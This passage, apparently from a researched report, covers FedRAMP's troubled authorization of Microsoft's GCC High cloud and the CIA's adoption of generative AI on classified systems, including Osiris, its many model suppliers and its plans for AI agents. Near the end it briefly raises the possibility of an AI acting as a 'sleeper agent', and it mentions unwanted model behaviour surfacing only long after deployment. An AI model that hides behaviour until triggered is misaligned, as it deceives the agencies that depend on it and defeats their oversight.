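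The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP then began its own review. FedRAMP staff asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They started with the email service and never moved on to the others. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 because it still could not see how the system protected data.

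A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. The new team managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High, and found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed security flaws. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions, because refusing would have affected agencies that already used it. A cover report warned those agencies of unknown risks.

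Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams and that Microsoft had found other ways to share the information. It also said it never received the second team's critical findings and has since met the conditions of the authorization. The company says its cloud products meet federal security requirements.

The investigation is a reason not to treat an authorization as proof that a service is secure, though it is not evidence of a flaw in the top-secret service. FedRAMP was under pressure because agencies already depended on GCC High. GPT-4 was also in place before its approval, but apparently only for testing, so refusing it would have disrupted much less work. ICD 503 also gives assessors more independence from the company because a government official appoints them, whereas Microsoft hired and paid the firms that assessed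 GCC High. Agencies may still rely on a contractor's assessment if it meets comparable standards, and Microsoft has not said whether they did so here.

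## The CIA's own plans for generative AI on classified data

The CIA built its own generative AI tool for unclassified material before Microsoft put GPT-4 in the top-secret cloud. Officials have since said that generative AI also runs on the CIA's top-secret systems. They have not named the models, and no known public statement identifies the CIA as a user of Microsoft's service.

### Osiris

In September 2023 Randy Nixon, who ran the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, said that his division would soon give all 18 US intelligence organisations a tool like ChatGPT. *CIA Builds Artificial Intelligence Tool in Rivalry With China* (Martin and Manson, 2023) reported that the tool would summarise and group open-source data, let analysts ask questions about it, and show them the original source of each piece of information. Policymakers and the public would not have access. The CIA did not say which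 model it would use or how it would stop information from leaking onto the internet.

By May 2024 the tool was publicly known as Osiris, and thousands of analysts were using it, according to Bajak. It wrote annotated summaries, and its chatbot answered follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said it ran on several models from commercial providers. He told the Associated Press that summarising was the agency's main use for language models, because no open-source analyst could digest everything the CIA collected in a day.

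In October 2024, Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early that year, said in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Ewbank, 2024) that Osiris "does not produce analytic products", the assessments that analysts write. It helps specialists make sense of large amounts of open-source material, question their assumptions and explore other scenarios.

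Osiris did not cover the secrets the CIA gathers through its officers and informants. William Burns, the agency's director at the time, had written in *Foreign Affairs* that analysts needed models able to digest both open-source and "clandestinely acquired information", as Bajak reported. "There is a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data," Sheetal Patel, the assistant director who led the CIA's Transnational and Technology Mission Center, said at a Vanderbilt University conference in April 2024, according to Manson. Patel believed the first country to do so would win, and she wanted it to be the United States. It is unclear from her quoted remarks how close the CIA was to that goal.

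### Many suppliers and separated data

In the interview that SecurityWeek published in May 2024, Mulchandani would not name any of the CIA's vendors. He said the agency was evaluating and using "practically all the high-runner LLMs" and had not tied itself to any group of models or companies, because models kept overtaking one another with each release.

The models in use included open-source ones, which the CIA could run on its own computers. The agency therefore did not necessarily need Microsoft or any other cloud company to put a language model on a classified network. When the interviewer asked whether Osiris was the CIA's only language model in large-scale use, Mulchandani replied, "That's the only one we have disclosed publicly."

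The CIA tries nearly every leading model, so it has probably tried GPT-4 in some form. That policy also gave it little reason to make Microsoft's version its main tool.

Mulchandani was less concerned about the choice of model than about the data, which agencies often keep separate for legal reasons. He gave no examples, but surveillance law is one. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as it stood in 2024, agencies could collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants, but court-approved rules limited how analysts could search that material for information about Americans. An analyst could run such a search to find foreign intelligence, but not to look into a neighbour.

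A chatbot that searches several databases at once has to follow the rules of each, and some of those rules depend on why the analyst is asking. This makes it harder to build than one that only has to check an analyst's clearance. Mulchandani said that new technologies might let agencies combine data while keeping encryption and privacy controls in place, but he did not say which ones the CIA was considering.

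### Evidence of classified use

The CIA could run generative AI on its own computers before Microsoft's launch. In March 2024 Gary Novotny, who managed one of the agency's software programmes, said that generative AI queries ran on an "on-premise platform", according to Nextgov/FCW's *The CIA is taking a 'crawl, walk, run' approach to GenAI*. He described a chatbot that saved analysts from searching databases and open-source websites by hand. He did not say whether the platform held classified data.

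Two months later, Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. He told the Associated Press that the agency already had generative AI tools "in production", meaning in regular use, but that would have been true even if Osiris were the only one.

That June, Lakshmi Raman, who led the CIA's work on AI, told an Amazon conference in Washington that US intelligence analysts were using generative AI in classified settings, according to Defense One. They used it to search for information, write, brainstorm and come up with counter-arguments. GPT-4 was then in the top-secret cloud only for testing, and Microsoft didn't announce that the government had authorized its service for top-secret work until more than six months later. Most of the analysts were therefore probably using something else, though some may have been taking part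 in limited trials of Microsoft's service. Raman was speaking about intelligence analysts in general, so they may not all have worked for the CIA.

Raman was more specific when she spoke at Vanderbilt again on 11 April 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the CIA had already deployed generative AI tools on its top-secret systems. Raman herself spoke of "a lot of work inside on our top secret fabric" and listed much the same uses as the year before, including summarising and helping analysts test their arguments. The government had authorized Microsoft's service by then, so it could have been one of these tools, but Raman did not name any.

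Her office had also built a central platform for deploying AI models and a searchable collection of tools and datasets, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). A shared platform suits an agency that wants to change models often, because the agency need not build a separate system for each one.

Israel Soong, the deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, later said in MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption* that the agency had deployed a chatbot. He said it was also working with four major cloud providers to obtain frontier models, the most capable ones available, and could in some cases offer its users a new model within seven to ten days of its release. The agency was building language models into analysts' daily work, he said, through retrieval-augmented generation, another name for grounding.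 The CIA therefore faces the problem Mulchandani described, since the software must determine which documents it may retrieve for each question.

### Whether the CIA uses Microsoft's service

Soong did not name the four cloud providers. Defense One's 2024 article discussed four large companies offering generative AI to the government: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If Soong meant the same four, the CIA gets models from Microsoft, probably including OpenAI's. This is the best public hint that the agency uses the Azure OpenAI Service, but Soong did not say which models came from which company or how highly classified the systems were.

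Soong's delivery time of seven to ten days does not match what Microsoft has announced about its top-secret cloud, where the shortest publicly known wait for an OpenAI model is 35 days, for GPT-5.2. He must have been referring to another supplier, a less sensitive system or a delivery that Microsoft did not announce.

The CIA has quite likely at least tested Microsoft's service, given its policy of trying all the leading models. Whether its analysts rely on the service is unknown.

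Some early coverage was more certain. Shortly after the launch, the University of Maryland ran the headline "CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis," but the article said the tool still had to go through testing and accreditation before wider use. It quoted an industry analyst, a computer scientist and Microsoft's William Chappell, but nobody from the CIA.

Tech.co's claim that the CIA had scrapped its own chatbot for failing to protect sensitive data was also wrong. In October 2024, Ewbank described Osiris as a working system. In April 2025, Raman mentioned an Open Source Enterprise tool, almost certainly Osiris, that was available to the whole intelligence community. Tech.co may have misread Manson, who wrote that the CIA's tool worked at unclassified levels and that the agencies wanted something for more sensitive data. The CIA had designed Osiris for open-source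 data, so its inability to handle classified data was not a failure.

Tech.co also presented Patel's remark about a race as a comment on the advantage Microsoft's model gave the CIA. She made the remark the month before the launch, and the words Manson quoted do not mention Microsoft.

### Other suppliers of classified models

Anthropic reached the intelligence agencies through Amazon, the first commercial cloud company to serve them. In June 2024, it put the two smaller Claude 3 models, Haiku and Sonnet, in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence community, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Defense One that his company was responsible for the model's security and relied on Amazon's experience with secure clouds. Amazon had been through the government's procedures many times, he said, so Anthropic did not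 have to "reinvent the wheel".

That November, Anthropic's deal with Palantir and Amazon offered Claude to both intelligence and defence agencies, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. Meta had recently opened its Llama models to defence partners. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models customised for national security work. An unnamed person familiar with the models said they could operate in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). If so, intelligence agencies could choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their most sensitive work.

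Other companies' early offers are weaker evidence of a choice of suppliers at the top-secret level. In 2024 Google was bringing Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, to some secure government systems, and Oracle was offering AI tools in its US government cloud. Defense One did not say that either company had a language model approved for top-secret data. Primer AI, a smaller company, listed two unnamed intelligence agencies among its customers, but Bajak mentioned only public sources, such as Twitter and Telegram, for its AI-powered search.

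A dispute in early 2026 gave the CIA another reason to use several suppliers. Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated its products a "supply chain risk", and President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Anthropic challenged the move in court.

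In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said, without naming Anthropic, that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. Mulchandani had wanted several suppliers so that the CIA could always use the best model, whereas Ellis wanted them so that no company's rules could stop the agency from doing something it considered lawful. Having several suppliers also protects the CIA when its own government turns against one of them, since an agency that depended entirely on Claude would have had to replace it when Trump gave his order.

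### "Smart risks" and AI agents

Director John Ratcliffe set out the CIA's current position at another Amazon conference in Washington on 30 June 2026. He said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He argued that no approach to new technology was free of risk and that the CIA had to move fast. Two years earlier, ODNI's John Beieler had warned of discovering a model's unwanted behaviour only years after deploying it. Ratcliffe did not address that danger directly, though his promise to correct course assumes that the CIA would notice a problem in time.

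Much of his speech was about buying technology. He said that before he took office, the CIA took up to 24 months on average to acquire a new product for the whole agency, then at least nine months to assess its security. Microsoft's service went from launch to announced authorization in eight and a half months, which was not unusually long by the CIA's standards.

The CIA (2026) announced a new acquisition framework in February to speed up its work with private companies. In his June speech, Ratcliffe said that the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and aimed to complete most acquisitions within six months. He did not say how many involved AI, or whether the new target included the security assessment. Trump also issued a national security memorandum in June that told intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, according to Collins (2026) in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing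 to Embrace AI*.

Ratcliffe had also turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation, which Ewbank used to run, into a Directorate of Mission Systems. The new directorate focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and no longer has open-source duties. The CIA was standardising its data and connecting its collections more closely, which should make it easier for a language model to search them together. Common formats do not remove the legal limits Mulchandani had described, which Ratcliffe did not mention.

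In his April speech, Ellis said that within a couple of years all of the CIA's platforms for analysts would include AI "co-workers", according to Politico's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). He called them "a kind of classified version of generative AI" and said they would help draft key judgments, edit text and check drafts against the agency's standards for analysis. His use of the future tense suggests that the tools Raman described in 2025 had not yet reached every platform.

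The CIA's longer-term plans rely on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. Soong imagined agents sorting overnight intelligence before analysts arrived, and later finding gaps in what the CIA knows and proposing ways to fill them. He wanted officers to spend 80% of their time thinking critically about intelligence instead of collecting it. The CIA also planned to give officers in remote or hostile places smaller models that work with little or no connection. These models would also be isolated, but would run near the officer instead of in a distant data centre like Microsoft's.

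Raman acknowledged in 2025 that some of the risks were unclear. She answered "We don't know" when her host at Vanderbilt asked whether an advanced AI could act as a "sleeper agent", like a spy who lives quietly in a country until called on.

In 2024, Ewbank stressed that Osiris did not produce analytic products. The CIA has since gone further. Ellis said it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Politico called the report autonomous, while Defense One wrote only that the CIA had used AI to generate it. Neither account gives the report's subject, names the model that wrote it, or says how much an analyst changed before anyone relied on it.
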